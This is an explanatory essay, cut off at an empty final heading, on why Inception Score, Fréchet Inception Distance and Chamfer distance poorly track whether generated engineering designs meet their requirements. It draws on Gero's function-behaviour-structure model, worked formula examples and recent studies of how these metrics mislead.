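# Why Inception Score, Fréchet Inception Distance and Chamfer Distance Are Weak Proxies for Design Validity

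## What makes a generated design valid

A design is valid if it meets the requirements and constraints that apply to it. Engineers use generative models, programs that take in a collection of examples and produce new ones of the same kind, to create designs such as bicycle frames, brackets, aerofoils and floor plans. Checking each design properly takes time, so researchers often compute a score instead. Three common scores come from other fields, and their inventors did not have engineering requirements in mind. The Inception Score and the Fréchet Inception Distance come from image synthesis and rely on a program that classifies photographs. The Chamfer distance, used in 3D reconstruction, measures how far the points on one shape lie from the points on another.

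Two designs can look alike even when only one is valid. *Beyond Statistical Similarity* (Regenwetter, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023) shows two bicycle frames that look the same at a glance. Under the same in-plane load, one bends by 0.05 cm and the other by 10.46 cm, roughly 200 times as far. The second frame has a joint where the tubes don't connect. According to the caption, most measures of distance would rank these two as the most similar designs in a dataset of thousands. This one pair shows that such a failure is possible, but not how often a generative model produces frames like the second one.

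### What it means to match a distribution

Training a generative model means adjusting its internal numbers until its output resembles the examples. We can picture each existing design as a point. Two measurements of a bicycle frame, such as seat tube length and head tube angle, place it on a flat chart, and a few hundred measurements place it in a space of a few hundred dimensions. Thousands of frames form a cloud that is dense where many designers made similar choices and thin elsewhere. That cloud is the distribution of the data, and a model matches it when its own designs form a cloud that is equally dense in the same places.

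Statisticians can put a number on the mismatch in several ways. One family of measures, the φ-divergences, works with ratios. For designs that fall into a few categories the formula is

D = Σ q · φ(p/q)

where q is a category's share of the existing designs, p is its share of the generated ones, and φ is a convex function (one that curves upwards) with φ(1) = 0. Choosing φ(t) = t log t gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the best-known member of the family. Suppose the collection is half road frames and half mountain frames, and the model produces 90% road frames. The ratios are 1.8 and 0.2, and the divergence comes to about 0.37. Had the model produced half of each, both ratios would be 1 and the divergence 0. Another family, the integral probability metrics, works with differences. Take a function that assigns a number to every design, average it over the existing designs and over the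 generated ones, and subtract. The metric is the largest gap that any function in some agreed class can produce.

If every frame from the model had a gap at a joint, the divergence in the example would not change, because it counts only road frames and mountain frames. A fuller description of each frame would capture the gap, and a model that matched the complete distribution of a collection of sound frames would produce only sound frames. If one in ten frames in the collection were cracked, a perfect match would also have one cracked frame in ten. But the complete comparison requires an estimate of how dense each cloud is at every point, which Regenwetter and colleagues describe as intractable for most problems with many dimensions, so each field uses shortcuts that suit its own kind of data. These shortcuts compare summaries of the designs, and a fault that the summary leaves out can't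 affect the result.

A single distance also conflates two problems. The generated designs may not resemble existing ones (a lack of realism), or they may resemble only some of them (a lack of coverage). A model that generates only excellent road bike frames lacks coverage, but it could have the same score as a model that lacks realism.

Similarity to the training data helps keep generated designs to the intended type. Regenwetter and colleagues point out that if a model is trained on centrifugal pumps and its designs resemble them, it should produce centrifugal pumps rather than reciprocating pumps or nonsense. But resemblance does not ensure that the generated pumps work, perform well, or are novel, and novelty is often the reason for using a generative model.

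Design researchers took the practice of scoring by similarity from image synthesis, along with the models. According to the same paper, generative models reached engineering design around 2016, two years after they had come to dominate image synthesis. The great majority of the models then proposed for design had similarity as their only training objective. The scores had earned some trust in image synthesis because the Fréchet Inception Distance agrees fairly well with people's judgements of how realistic a picture looks, and people agree with one another far more about realistic pictures than about realistic designs.

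### How a computer stores a design

The format in which a design is stored limits what a comparison can detect. The simplest format is an image, a grid of pixels. If a frame one metre long spans an image 256 pixels wide, each pixel covers about 4 mm, so a 1 mm gap between two tubes can disappear. A point cloud is a list of x, y and z coordinates taken from the surface of a shape. It doesn't record which points belong to the same piece of metal, so that can only be guessed from their spacing.

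A mesh specifies how the points connect by joining them into triangles, but it can still have holes or triangles that cut through one another. Engineers mostly work with boundary representations, or B-reps, which describe a solid by its faces, edges and vertices and record which faces meet along each edge. A computer-aided design (CAD) program contains the instructions for building the solid, such as drawing a circle, extruding it by 20 mm and cutting a hole. Changing one number in these instructions changes the part, and one bad instruction can prevent the program from producing a part at all.

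Scoring a design often means converting it to a format that holds less information. Computing a Fréchet Inception Distance for brackets represented as CAD programs requires running the programs and rendering images of the results. Computing a Chamfer distance requires sampling points from the surfaces. A joint that the B-rep described exactly becomes a few pixels or points. Even an exact description of a frame's shape is not enough to calculate how far it will bend, because that also depends on the material, the load and where the frame is held.

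### Function, behaviour and structure

In *Design Prototypes* (1990), John Gero, a design researcher at the University of Sydney, distinguishes a designed object's structure, function and behaviour. Its structure is its elements and the relationships between them, its function is what it is for, and its behaviour is what it does as a result of its structure. Gero needs behaviour to link the other two because "there is no function in structure". People learn from experience to connect structure with function, and the connection is then hard to unlearn, so copying seems to be part of a photocopier's structure. A person can sometimes go straight from a function to a structure by looking up a part in a catalogue, but Gero doesn't count that as designing.

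Behaviour comes in two versions. Expected behaviour is what the object would have to do in order to serve its function, and a designer can work it out before there is any object to examine. Actual behaviour is what a given structure does, and the designer derives it from the structure by analysis. Gero's name for the comparison between them is evaluation. With F for function, S for structure, Be for expected behaviour and Bs for the behaviour of the structure, the scheme is:

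- F → Be (formulation)
- Be → S (synthesis)
- S → Bs (analysis)
- Be ↔ Bs (evaluation)

Gero's example is a window. Its functions include letting in daylight, controlling ventilation, providing a view and using the winter sun. Its structure is the glazing and the frame, with their dimensions and materials. Its behaviours include how much light it lets through, how fast air passes through it and how much heat the room gains from the sun.

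Suppose a designer decides that a room needs 400 watts from the winter sun, which is an expected behaviour. Gero's formula for the actual behaviour multiplies the area of the glass by the average strength of the sunlight and by a factor for how much of that sunlight the glass transmits and absorbs. With illustrative values of 1.5 square metres, 300 watts per square metre and 0.7, the gain is 315 watts. In evaluation, the designer compares this with the expected 400 watts and finds that the window falls short. The designer can then change the structure, for example by using 2 square metres of the same glass, which would give 420 watts. If no change of structure is enough, the designer has to change the expected behaviour, which Gero calls reformulation. Reformulation can also happen when a structure turns out to do something useful that nobody had asked for.

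The strength of the sunlight depends on the site and isn't in any drawing of the window. Gero classes such values as "context" and requires the designer to bring them in from outside. For the same reason, no one can tell from a set of drawings alone whether a window is valid without also knowing where it will go and what it has to do there. A window can also look right but fail to ventilate. If the opening part is drawn as one piece with the frame, the window looks like any other from the front, but no air can pass through it.

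### The dispute over "function"

Gero's account is still in use. Its two founding papers had almost 4,500 citations as of 2022, according to his web page *design ontologies*. The later paper, *The situated function-behaviour-structure framework* (Gero and Kannengiesser, 2004), divides designing into eight processes, compared with six activities in the 1990 article, and allows for a context that changes while the designer works. The sequence from function to expected behaviour to structure still appears in *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), a review of work on failure mode and effects analysis, a method for listing the ways a product could fail.

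Most criticism of the model concerns the word "function". Dorst and Vermaas (2005), in *John Gero's function-behaviour-structure model of designing*, found at least two versions of the model in the work of Gero's group. They asked where each version moves from describing an object physically to describing what people intend with it, and they questioned the model's empirical standing. Vermaas and Dorst (2007), in *On the conceptual framework of John Gero's FBS-model and the prescriptive aims*, argued more sharply that the model has no stable definition of function and that it tries both to describe how people design and to prescribe how they should. They added that design methodologists generally had struggled with these problems for forty years, and hoped that philosophers might help by settling the definition of function.

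Galle (2009), in *The ontology of Gero's FBS model of designing*, found that their own tidied-up version also needed amendment in its assumptions about what exists. He offered two alternatives but did not claim that either would be of immediate practical use to designers. Garbacz, Borgo and colleagues (2011), in *Two ontology-driven formalisations of functions and their comparison*, still wrote that the meaning of function had "changed back and forth" across texts by Gero and his collaborators from 1990, 1998 and 2004.

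A window shows how the meaning of "function" can shift. Vermaas (2013), in *The coexistence of engineering meanings of function*, picks out two of the functions that Gero and Kannengiesser give a window, "providing view" and "controlling noise". A view is something a person wants, while noise control is closer to a physical effect, which the window has whether or not anybody is in the room.

Vermaas, himself one of the critics, also gives the best reply to the criticism in the same paper. He argues that engineers do better with several meanings of function than with one. A full account of a device would cover five layers: the user's goal, the user's actions, and the device's function, behaviour and structure. Methods used in practice skip some layers to keep things simple, and the meaning of function expands to cover the missing ones. Gero's method leaves out the user's actions and treats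 goal and function as the same, so function there means purpose. A method that leaves out behaviour as well as actions uses function to mean intended behaviour. This adequately explains why the meaning differs between methods. It explains less well why the meaning shifts within a single author's work, although Vermaas suggests that even there a loose term may let engineers reason more freely.

Little of this matters for judging generated designs. A frame's geometry, its material and the laws of physics determine how far it bends under a given load. Neither that amount nor whether it exceeds a limit depends on how we define "function", so the word can keep its plain sense of what a design is for.

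Much of an object's function depends on things outside the object. Vermaas repeats an example from the engineers Yoshinobu Kitamura and Riichiro Mizoguchi, as do Garbacz and colleagues. A heat exchanger moves heat from a warmer fluid to a colder one wherever it is installed. Its function is to give heat when it is used as a heater and to remove heat when it is used as a radiator, though its structure and behaviour are the same in both cases. So a design can pass every test of its behaviour and still be wrong for its function, if whoever translated that function into expected behaviours chose them badly.

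### Proxies and their errors

A proxy is a score that people use in place of a quality that is harder to measure. The word "valid" can describe both a design and the measure used to score it. A design is valid if it meets its requirements, and a measure is valid if its scores track the quality it is meant to represent. A Chamfer distance can correctly measure the distance between two surfaces and still be a poor guide to whether a bracket will hold.

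A proxy can give a good score to an invalid design or set of designs, which is a false pass, or a bad score to a valid one, which is a false fail. The broken bicycle frame, scored by its likeness to the sound one, is a false pass. A false fail might be a frame with an unusual arrangement of tubes that carries the rider well but scores badly because nothing in the collection looks like it. None of the three scores comes with a pass mark. Researchers mostly use them to rank models or designs, and in a ranking, a false pass is an invalid design that places above a valid one.

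The possible errors depend partly on whether a score describes one design or a whole set. Regenwetter and colleagues call these point metrics and set metrics. An engineer may be able to use a set score to choose between two models, but not to choose which of a thousand generated brackets to make. The engineer can easily average point scores over a set but can't recover one bracket's score from a set score. Regenwetter and colleagues also separate scores that need a reference, meaning an existing design or set of designs for comparison, from scores that don't.

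| Score | What it applies to | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Inception Score | a set of images | none |
| Fréchet Inception Distance | a set of images | a set of real images |
| Chamfer distance | one shape | another shape |
| Bending under load, against a limit | one design | none |

The last row needs a requirement, such as "no more than 2 mm under this load", rather than a reference. An engineer can defend or dispute that requirement, and many different frames can meet it. A reference is another design or a collection of designs, and any departure from it tends to worsen the score, even one that makes the frame stiffer. The Inception Score doesn't compare designs with a reference, but it still depends on the photographs used to train its classifier.

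The three scores are weak proxies for design validity partly because none of them takes a load or a requirement as input. The Inception Score uses pictures of the generated designs and compares the classifier's output for each picture with its outputs for the whole set. The Fréchet Inception Distance compares pictures of the generated designs with pictures of reference designs, and the Chamfer distance compares two sets of points. In Gero's terms, all three compare structure, or pictures of it, with other structure, and they never derive behaviour. Two designs that yield identical pictures, or identical points, must therefore get identical scores, even if they bend very differently.

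Similarity scores may still be useful, because behaviour depends on structure, and a design that closely resembles a sound one may well be sound. If better scores reliably went along with fewer broken joints and less bending, an engineer could use them as a first filter. Regenwetter and colleagues object that similarity is "often overprioritized" in design, but they don't ask anyone to give up similarity scores. Engineers can only find out how well the filter works by scoring and testing the same designs.

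## How the Inception Score works and what it leaves out

The Inception Score rises when an image classifier is confident about what each generated image shows and when the images together cover many classes. Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed it in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (2016) as a substitute for human judges. They were working on generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one neural network makes images while a second tries to tell them from real ones. This training does not produce a number for comparing two finished models, so the team asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, to separate real pictures from generated ones. The results varied with the task's set-up and the workers' motivation, and changed drastically once the workers got feedback on their mistakes and learned what to look for.

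The team checked the new score against these workers' judgments using CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs only 32 pixels wide. Workers who saw an even mix of real and generated pictures sorted 78.7% of them correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. When the team kept only the top 1% of images by Inception Score, accuracy fell to 71.4%. Images that scored well were therefore somewhat harder to tell from photographs, which is modest but direct evidence that the score worked as a proxy for how realistic a picture looks to people.

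### From pictures to a number

The classifier is the Inception network, which learned to sort photographs from ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes. The calculation has four steps:

1. The classifier takes one image and returns a probability for each class. A picture of a castle might get 0.9 for "castle", 0.05 for "church" and tiny amounts for everything else.
2. Averaging these probabilities over all the images gives the mix of classes in the set.
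3. For each image, the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far its own probabilities lie from that average.
4. The score is the exponential of the average divergence.

As a formula:

IS = exp( E[ KL( p(y|x) || p(y) ) ] )

Here x is an image and y is a class. The classifier gives class y the probability p(y|x) for image x, and p(y) is the average of that probability over the whole set. For one image, the KL divergence is the sum over all classes of p(y|x) · ln( p(y|x) / p(y) ). E is the average over images, and exp raises e to the power of that average. Salimans and colleagues added the exponential only to make the values easier to compare.

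Unlike in the earlier example of road and mountain frames, both sides of this comparison come from the generated images.

The score can range from 1 to the number of classes, which is 1,000 for ImageNet. It also can't exceed the number of images, which is one reason to use a large set. Salimans and colleagues recommend about 50,000.

A classifier with only three classes (dog, car and teapot) makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Each row of the table describes a set of three images.

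| Probabilities for dog, car and teapot | Average over the set | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) | (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | 3 |
| (1, 0, 0) for all three images | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) for all three images | (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | 1 |
| (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) | (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | 1.58 |

In the first row, each image has a probability of 1 for a class whose average probability is ⅓. The ratio is 3, the divergence is ln 3 (about 1.10), and the score is exp(ln 3), which is 3. In the second and third rows, every image's class probabilities match the average, so the divergence is 0 and the score is exp(0), which is 1. Three perfect pictures of dogs thus get the same score as three grey smudges. The last row has the same even spread as the first, but a drop in confidence from 100% to 80% cuts the score almost in half.

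*A Note on the Inception Score* (Barratt and Sharma, 2018) expresses the logarithm of the score as H(y) − H(y|x), where H is entropy, a measure of how widely probabilities are spread. H(y) is the entropy of the classifier's average prediction across all the images, and H(y|x) is the average entropy of its prediction for a single image. The score is therefore roughly the number of classes the classifier can tell apart in the set.

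### Failures on photographs

*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017), the paper that introduced the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), criticised the Inception Score for making no use of real images. Barratt and Sharma (2018) illustrate the consequence with numbers instead of images. Their real data come from two overlapping bell curves, one centred on −1 and the other on +1. Numbers near 0 could belong to either curve, so even the best possible classifier often can't label them with confidence, and the real data score below the maximum of 2. A generator that produces only enormous negative and enormous positive numbers, in equal shares, gets the maximum score because the classifier can label every number with confidence, even though these numbers look nothing like the real data.

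The Inception Score also does not penalise copying. A model that simply reproduces its training images can score very well, so Barratt and Sharma want researchers to report a check for memorised images alongside the score.

Researchers have disagreed about whether the score detects collapse, in which a model makes only a few kinds of image. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (Borji, 2018) lists failure to detect collapse among the score's weaknesses but also cites contrary results, and Salimans and colleagues found low scores for partly collapsed models. Both findings are consistent with the formula. The average narrows and the score drops if a model stops making cars and teapots, but the score stays at 3 if it makes the same dog, the same car and the same teapot over and over. *Gaussian Mixture Generative Adversarial Networks for Diverse Datasets* (2018) distinguishes variety across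 classes, which the score measures, from variety within a class, which it does not measure. In Borji's extreme case, a model that memorises one picture for each ImageNet class would score highly, though FID would detect the problem.

The score also depends on which version of the classifier is used. Barratt and Sharma ran the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs through two versions of the Inception network that are almost equally accurate on ImageNet photographs (77.2% and 77.7%). One version gave a score of 9.7 and the other 10.9. They thought such differences could easily account for the advances that papers were then reporting as state of the art.

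The Inception Score fails most dramatically when images are optimised for it directly. Barratt and Sharma started from images of random noise, assigned each a class, cycling through all 1,000, and repeatedly adjusted every pixel in whichever direction raised the classifier's probability for that class. The resulting images scored 986 out of a possible 1,000. Doing the same to the output of a GAN produced a score of about 900, but the images looked no more natural than before. Salimans and colleagues had already called the score a "rough guide" for models trained in some other way, and warned that optimising it would produce images that fool the classifier.

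### The score in 2026

The Inception Score is still in use despite its critics' advice, mostly as an extra column beside FID. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, report both so that readers can compare their results with earlier work. *Imagine Before You Draw* (2026) and *Unifying Distributional Training for One-Step Visual Generation* (2026) also report it for ImageNet pictures, though the second uses other measures for pictures generated from text prompts. Some papers from the last few months leave it out. *Few-Step Generation via Data-Space Iteration* (2026) relies on FID for image quality, and Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Fault in Our Metrics*, omit the Inception Score from their main benchmark of image generators. These papers are too few to show how common the score now is.

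Generated images can also score higher than real photographs. Salimans and colleagues got their highest scores from real photographs in 2016, and Borji suggested treating the score of real images as an upper bound. But in the main comparison by Yang and colleagues, 50,000 real ImageNet photographs score 232.2, and every generator scores higher, from 256.7 to 318.8. When people chose between real and generated pictures, they still preferred the real ones, even against the strongest generator in the test.

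Real photographs are often cluttered, which may explain the result. Barratt and Sharma measured the classifier's average uncertainty on ImageNet photographs at 1.97 bits, about the same as an even choice among four classes. At that level of uncertainty, a perfectly even spread over 1,000 classes would give a score of only about 255. A generator can exceed that score by making pictures that are easier to classify than real scenes. For design, this resembles a false pass and a false fail at once, because the images that people judge worse get the better score.

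It is also risky to compare scores across papers. Barratt and Sharma obtained about 64 for 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, while Yang and colleagues obtained 232.2 for the same number of photographs. Vashist and colleagues report about 331 for real photographs from the training set, which the classifier had already seen.

### Pictures of engineering parts

ImageNet's classes include more than a hundred dog breeds and a few mechanical parts, such as screws and disc brakes, but no brackets. The classifier's probabilities for these classes must add up to 1, so it has to divide them among dogs, castles, padlocks and the rest even when the picture shows none of these.

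The Inception network can misclassify even ordinary photographs when they come from a dataset other than ImageNet. The ten classes of CIFAR-10 are familiar things such as horses, ships and trucks, but Barratt and Sharma found that "milk can", "threshing machine" and "fox squirrel" were among the ten classes the network predicted most often for CIFAR-10 photographs. The network's average uncertainty was 4.66 bits, closer to the 6.51 bits for random noise than to the 1.97 bits for ImageNet photographs. Barratt and Sharma concluded that the original score is suitable only for models trained on ImageNet.

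Researchers have not always followed that advice. *Benchmarking Vanilla GAN, DCGAN, and WGAN Architectures for MRI Reconstruction* (2026) applies the score to medical scans as an exploratory measure, although ImageNet has no class for a brain scan. One of the three models never reached half the score of the others, and the paper presents this as proof that the model can't produce high-quality output. The gap could just as well reflect which everyday objects the scans resembled.

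Suppose a model generates 300 brackets, all without bolt holes, and the classifier labels a rendered picture of each. It labels 100 as hooks, 100 as padlocks and 100 as can openers, each with probability 1. As with the dog, the car and the teapot, the score is 3, but this is a false pass because none of the brackets can be mounted.

A second model generates 300 brackets that all fit the mount and carry the load. They look much alike because they all meet the same requirement, and the classifier labels every one a hook. The set gets a score of 1, the lowest possible, which is a false fail. The figures are invented, but the ranking follows from the formula. The useless brackets score higher than the sound ones because the classifier mislabels them as more kinds of object. A strict requirement may tend to lower the score because it leaves less room for the parts to differ.

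The camera angle can also affect the score. If a bracket looks like a hook from the front, a padlock from the side and a can opener from above, three pictures of it from those angles could score 3, while three pictures from the same angle could score 1.

A confident classification also does not mean that the parts of an object fit together. When Salimans and colleagues trained a GAN on ImageNet, it produced animals with recognisable fur, eyes and noses in anatomically impossible arrangements. They describe their score as a measure of "objectness", which can be high even when the parts of the object are in the wrong places.

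Barratt and Sharma propose training the classifier on the same kind of data as the generative model. For designs, that might mean classes such as bracket, flange and gear. The classifier would no longer confuse brackets with padlocks. But a model that makes only brackets would score close to 1 however good they were, and the classifier would probably still label a cracked bracket as a bracket.

Suppose an engineer trained a classifier to label brackets as sound or unsound, and it was always right and completely confident. A set in which every bracket is sound would score 1, while a set in which half the brackets fail would get the maximum score of 2.

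## How the Fréchet Inception Distance works and where it fails on images

Unlike the Inception Score, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares generated images with real ones. Lower scores are better, and a set compared with an exact copy of itself scores 0. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, by Martin Heusel and colleagues, is mostly about a way to make GAN training more stable, and it introduced FID to show that the method worked. FID has since become the standard measure of progress in image synthesis.

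FID is named after the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet. Wu (2026), in *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances*, traces the idea from Fréchet's 1906 thesis, which defines a distance between curves, to his 1957 paper on the distance between two probability distributions. FID is based on the 1957 distance. If each distribution is a heap of sand, the distance is the least effort needed to reshape one heap into the other, where moving a grain twice as far takes four times the effort. Calculating this directly from thousands of images takes a great deal of computation and data. As *MIND* (2026) explains, FID avoids this by replacing each distribution with a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution), because a short formula gives the distance between two bell curves.

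### From images to a distance

The calculation has four steps:

1. The Inception network processes each image, but FID ignores its class probabilities. It uses the 2,048 numbers that the network computes just before them, which are the image's features.
2. Averaging each feature over a set of images gives the set's mean.
3. The set's covariance records how much each feature varies and how each pair of features varies together.
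4. A formula combines the means and covariances of the two sets.

The formula is:

FID = |m − mᵣ|² + Tr( C + Cᵣ − 2(C Cᵣ)^½ )

Here m and C are the mean and covariance of the generated images, and mᵣ and Cᵣ are those of the real ones. The first term is the sum of the squared differences between the feature means. Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and the power ½ is a matrix square root.

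With one feature, the formula becomes (m − mᵣ)² + (s − sᵣ)², where m is the mean and s is the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. Statisticians write N(1, 4) for a bell curve with mean 1 and variance 4.

| Real | Generated | Means | Standard deviations | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(0, 1) | N(0, 1) | (0 − 0)² = 0 | (1 − 1)² = 0 | 0 |
| N(0, 1) | N(1, 1) | (1 − 0)² = 1 | (1 − 1)² = 0 | 1 |
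| N(0, 1) | N(1, 4) | (1 − 0)² = 1 | (2 − 1)² = 1 | 2 |

With more than one feature, the distance also depends on how the features vary together. Suppose two features each have mean 0 and variance 1 in both sets, but they always rise and fall together in the photographs and vary independently in the generated images. The formula gives a distance of 4 − 2√2, or about 1.17, even though each feature's mean and variance are the same in both sets.

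Heusel's team reasoned that two distributions are identical if every polynomial in the features has the same average under both. "For practical reasons", they kept only the first- and second-degree polynomials, whose averages give the mean and covariance.

They then tested the distance on photographs of celebrities' faces. They blurred the photographs, twisted them into a swirl, covered parts of them with black rectangles, added noise, added black and white specks, and mixed in unrelated ImageNet pictures. FID rose steadily with the damage in all six tests, while the Inception Score fluctuated, stayed flat or moved the wrong way. The swirl is the most interesting case for design because it keeps the parts of a face but moves them out of place, and FID can evidently respond to misplaced parts if they look wrong enough.

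### Sets that share a mean and a covariance

Very different sets can have the same mean and covariance. A set in which half the values are +1 and half are −1 has mean 0 and variance 1, so its FID from N(0, 1) is 0, although none of its values lies near the mean. If the values were errors in the size of a bolt hole, and a bracket fitted only when the error was within 0.5 in either direction, about 38% of the brackets from N(0, 1) would fit, but none from the ±1 set would.

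Chen (2026) states the general rule in *What FID Hides*, though earlier researchers had also noticed it. For any distribution with some spread and finite variances, there is a different distribution with the same mean and covariance, so the FID between them is 0. If the first distribution isn't a bell curve, the second can be the bell curve with the same mean and covariance. If the first is a bell curve, the second can be built by starting at its mean and moving one standard deviation up or down along each main axis, with a coin toss deciding each direction. This produces a set of separate points, like the +1 and −1 in the example.

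This proves that such distributions exist, but not that anyone can make images with the right features. Chen made such images by starting from 512 images of random noise, each 64 pixels wide, and adjusting their pixels until the mean and covariance of their features came close to those of a set of ImageNet photographs. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7. Real photographs held out of the reference set scored 58.6. When Chen repeated the experiment with CIFAR-10, the noise scored 31.1 and the photographs 76.0.

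All four scores are very high, since good image generators now score below 2. They are high because the image sets are small. A set of 512 images can vary in at most 511 independent directions, but there are 2,048 features, so each set has zero variance in about three-quarters of the directions. Those directions differ between two random samples of photographs. The noise images also had an unfair advantage, because Chen fitted them to the same sample used to score them, so they matched its random variation too.

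A larger test removes that advantage. Working with features alone, Chen drew 25,000 points from a two-peaked distribution with the right mean and covariance. They scored 2.00, while the real features scored 1.99. With enough data, then, we should expect a well-matched fake to tie with real photographs rather than beat them, which would still be a false pass.

### Training a generator on the score

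Chen's noise is easy to recognize as useless, but a low FID might also mislead when the images look reasonable. Yang and colleagues tested this by training generators to minimize FID directly. Earlier attempts had struggled because a reliable FID needs tens of thousands of images, while one training step handles about a thousand. Yang and colleagues therefore kept a running average of the features' mean and covariance over many steps and adjusted the generator using only the newest images.

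The reference was ImageNet's training photographs. The validation set, a separate 50,000 real photographs, scored 1.68 against it, while the best generators trained on FID alone scored 0.72. By this measure, their images are closer to the training photographs than other real photographs are. Yet people can still tell generated images from photographs, and in the vote mentioned in the previous section, they preferred the real pictures to those from a closely related generator with an FID of 0.77.

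Yang and colleagues therefore propose a ratio based on the features of six different networks. Using each network's features, they divide the generated images' distance from the training photographs by the validation photographs' distance from them. They average the six results, so a score of 1 means the generated images are, on average, as close to the training photographs as the validation photographs are. The table shows one of their smaller generators before and after training on FID.

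| Network supplying the features | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1.98 | 0.48 |
| ConvNeXt | 1.93 | 1.26 |
| DINOv2 | 10.13 | 7.52 |
| MAE | 13.81 | 8.51 |
| SigLIP | 31.03 | 26.02 |
| CLIP | 23.30 | 21.07 |
| Average | 13.70 | 10.81 |

After training, the images' Fréchet distance is half that of real photographs when measured in Inception's features. It is still 21 times that of real photographs when measured in the features of CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with captions.

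The best model in the main comparison has a ratio of 1.89, and a version that generates larger images has a ratio of 1.81. Both were trained on three of the six feature spaces at once, so the ratio is only partly an independent check of them. The ratio also relies on means and covariances, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge.

Their results include good evidence in FID's favour, because they show that lowering the distance can make images better. All six ratios in the table improved, although the generator had trained on only one of them, and the team judged its images visibly better than before. People also preferred the generators trained on three feature spaces to the originals in all three model families the team tested.

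Improving a generator's FID doesn't always improve its six-space ratio. Another generator's FID improved from 1.97 to 0.72 while its ratio worsened from 7.66 to 10.18. Part of the loss may have a different cause, because the training also converted the model from making each image in many steps to making it in one. Vashist and colleagues used a different score on what appear to be the same two kinds of generator, and also found that one had improved and the other had got worse. In a stress test, Yang and colleagues pushed a generator much harder and lowered its FID from 3.31 to 2.09, but its images had unnatural colours and obvious flaws, and its ratio rose to 50.66.

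The starting point probably explains much of the difference between these results and Chen's. A generator that already makes recognisable animals and buildings tends to keep making similar images when training nudges its mean and covariance towards the target. Random noise can reach the same target without ever showing an animal, so the score alone isn't enough to tell the two cases apart.

### When better images score worse

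FID can also produce false fails. Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it in steps. More steps reduce numerical errors and usually improve the pictures. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (Lee and Kim, 2026) compared images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used diffusion model, with photographs of everyday scenes from the COCO dataset. As the number of steps rose from 15 to 50, the pictures improved according to ImageReward, an automatic score trained on people's preferences, but FID got worse. Lee and Kim call this "sign reversal". It also occurs when users turn up the setting that makes pictures follow their prompts more closely.

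Splitting FID into contributions from separate directions in the feature space, which add up to the whole, helps show why it rose. At 50 steps, one direction out of 2,048 accounted for 24% of the distance. A comparison with 24 photographic concepts, such as brightness and depth of field, showed that this direction mostly tracked how simple a picture's composition was, from cluttered scenes to single subjects. It accounted for about two-thirds of the rise in FID. As the generated pictures improved, they became tidier and so less like COCO's cluttered photographs.

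FID correctly registered the pictures' move away from COCO, but it is a mistake to read that distance as a loss of quality. A similar mistake could occur in design, where a generator might learn to leave out needless material that is common in the reference.

FID results depend heavily on the reference set. Lee and Pak (2026), in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, tested the same generator against six image collections. As the pictures improved, FID improved with two collections of faces but got worse with COCO, Flickr30K and ImageNet. The sixth collection fell in between. Faces resemble one another, so their features lie close together, while the features of everyday scenes are more scattered. A measure of how tightly each collection's features cluster explained about 71% of the variation in these trends.

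Six collections and one generator are a small sample, and ImageReward is only a proxy for quality. But the pattern has a plausible explanation. FID mostly followed realism for the faces but followed coverage more closely for the three scattered collections, and a generator can lose coverage while each of its pictures gets better.

The features can also miss differences that people readily notice, because a network that recognises objects learns to ignore differences that don't affect the label. *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) points out that these include texture and sharpness. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) summarises earlier findings that FID rated diffusion models less favourably on faces than people did, and that it is sensitive to how closely the mix of ImageNet classes in the generated images matches the mix in the reference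 images.

### Sample size and image resizing

FID comes out too high on average when the sets are small. Vashist and colleagues show the size of the effect by scoring random samples of ImageNet's training photographs against the full training set. A perfect generator could do no better than this, so the true distance is 0. The scores were:

| Photographs in the sample | FID | FID × number of photographs |
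|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.13 | 41,300 |
| 30,000 | 1.37 | 41,100 |
| 50,000 | 0.85 | 42,500 |

The last column hardly changes, so the error shrinks in proportion to the number of images and makes up almost the entire score. The same figures show that FID doesn't detect copying. A model that memorised 50,000 of these photographs would score 0.85, about half the 1.68 that Yang and colleagues report for real validation photographs.

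This error can also affect published records. Yang and colleagues scored their best generators with 50,000 images and got 0.72, while Vashist and colleagues used 100,000 and got 0.39 for what appear to be the same models. Halving the error in the table's last row would lower a score by about 0.4, so the larger sample could account for the whole difference.

The error can change how generators rank because it depends on how each generator's features vary. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026; a different Chen), in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, cite an artificial example with 2,048 features in which scores from 50,000 samples consistently put two distributions in the wrong order. They also prove that, for bell curves, the error can grow with the square of the number of features, so doubling the features could require four times as many images to keep the error the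 same.

Small samples can also hide a loss of variety. Chen took sets of 200 items, shrank the spread of some slightly and others severely, and compared one of each kind in pairs. The severely shrunken set got the worse FID in only 27 of 100 pairs, fewer than the 50 expected by chance. A likely reason is that a less varied set has less sampling error, which can outweigh the real difference.

FID also depends on how the images are resized. The Inception network that Yang and colleagues used takes images 299 pixels wide, but their generators make images 256 or 512 pixels wide, so software has to resize every image first. When shrinking a pattern of one-pixel-wide black and white stripes to half its width, a program that keeps every second pixel produces solid black or solid white, while one that averages neighbouring pixels produces grey. The network then computes different features from the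 same original, which changes the FID. Resizing distorts thin lines and sharp edges most, and engineering drawings are full of both. Two FIDs are therefore comparable only if the same software prepared both sets of images.

### Repairs and the weaknesses they address

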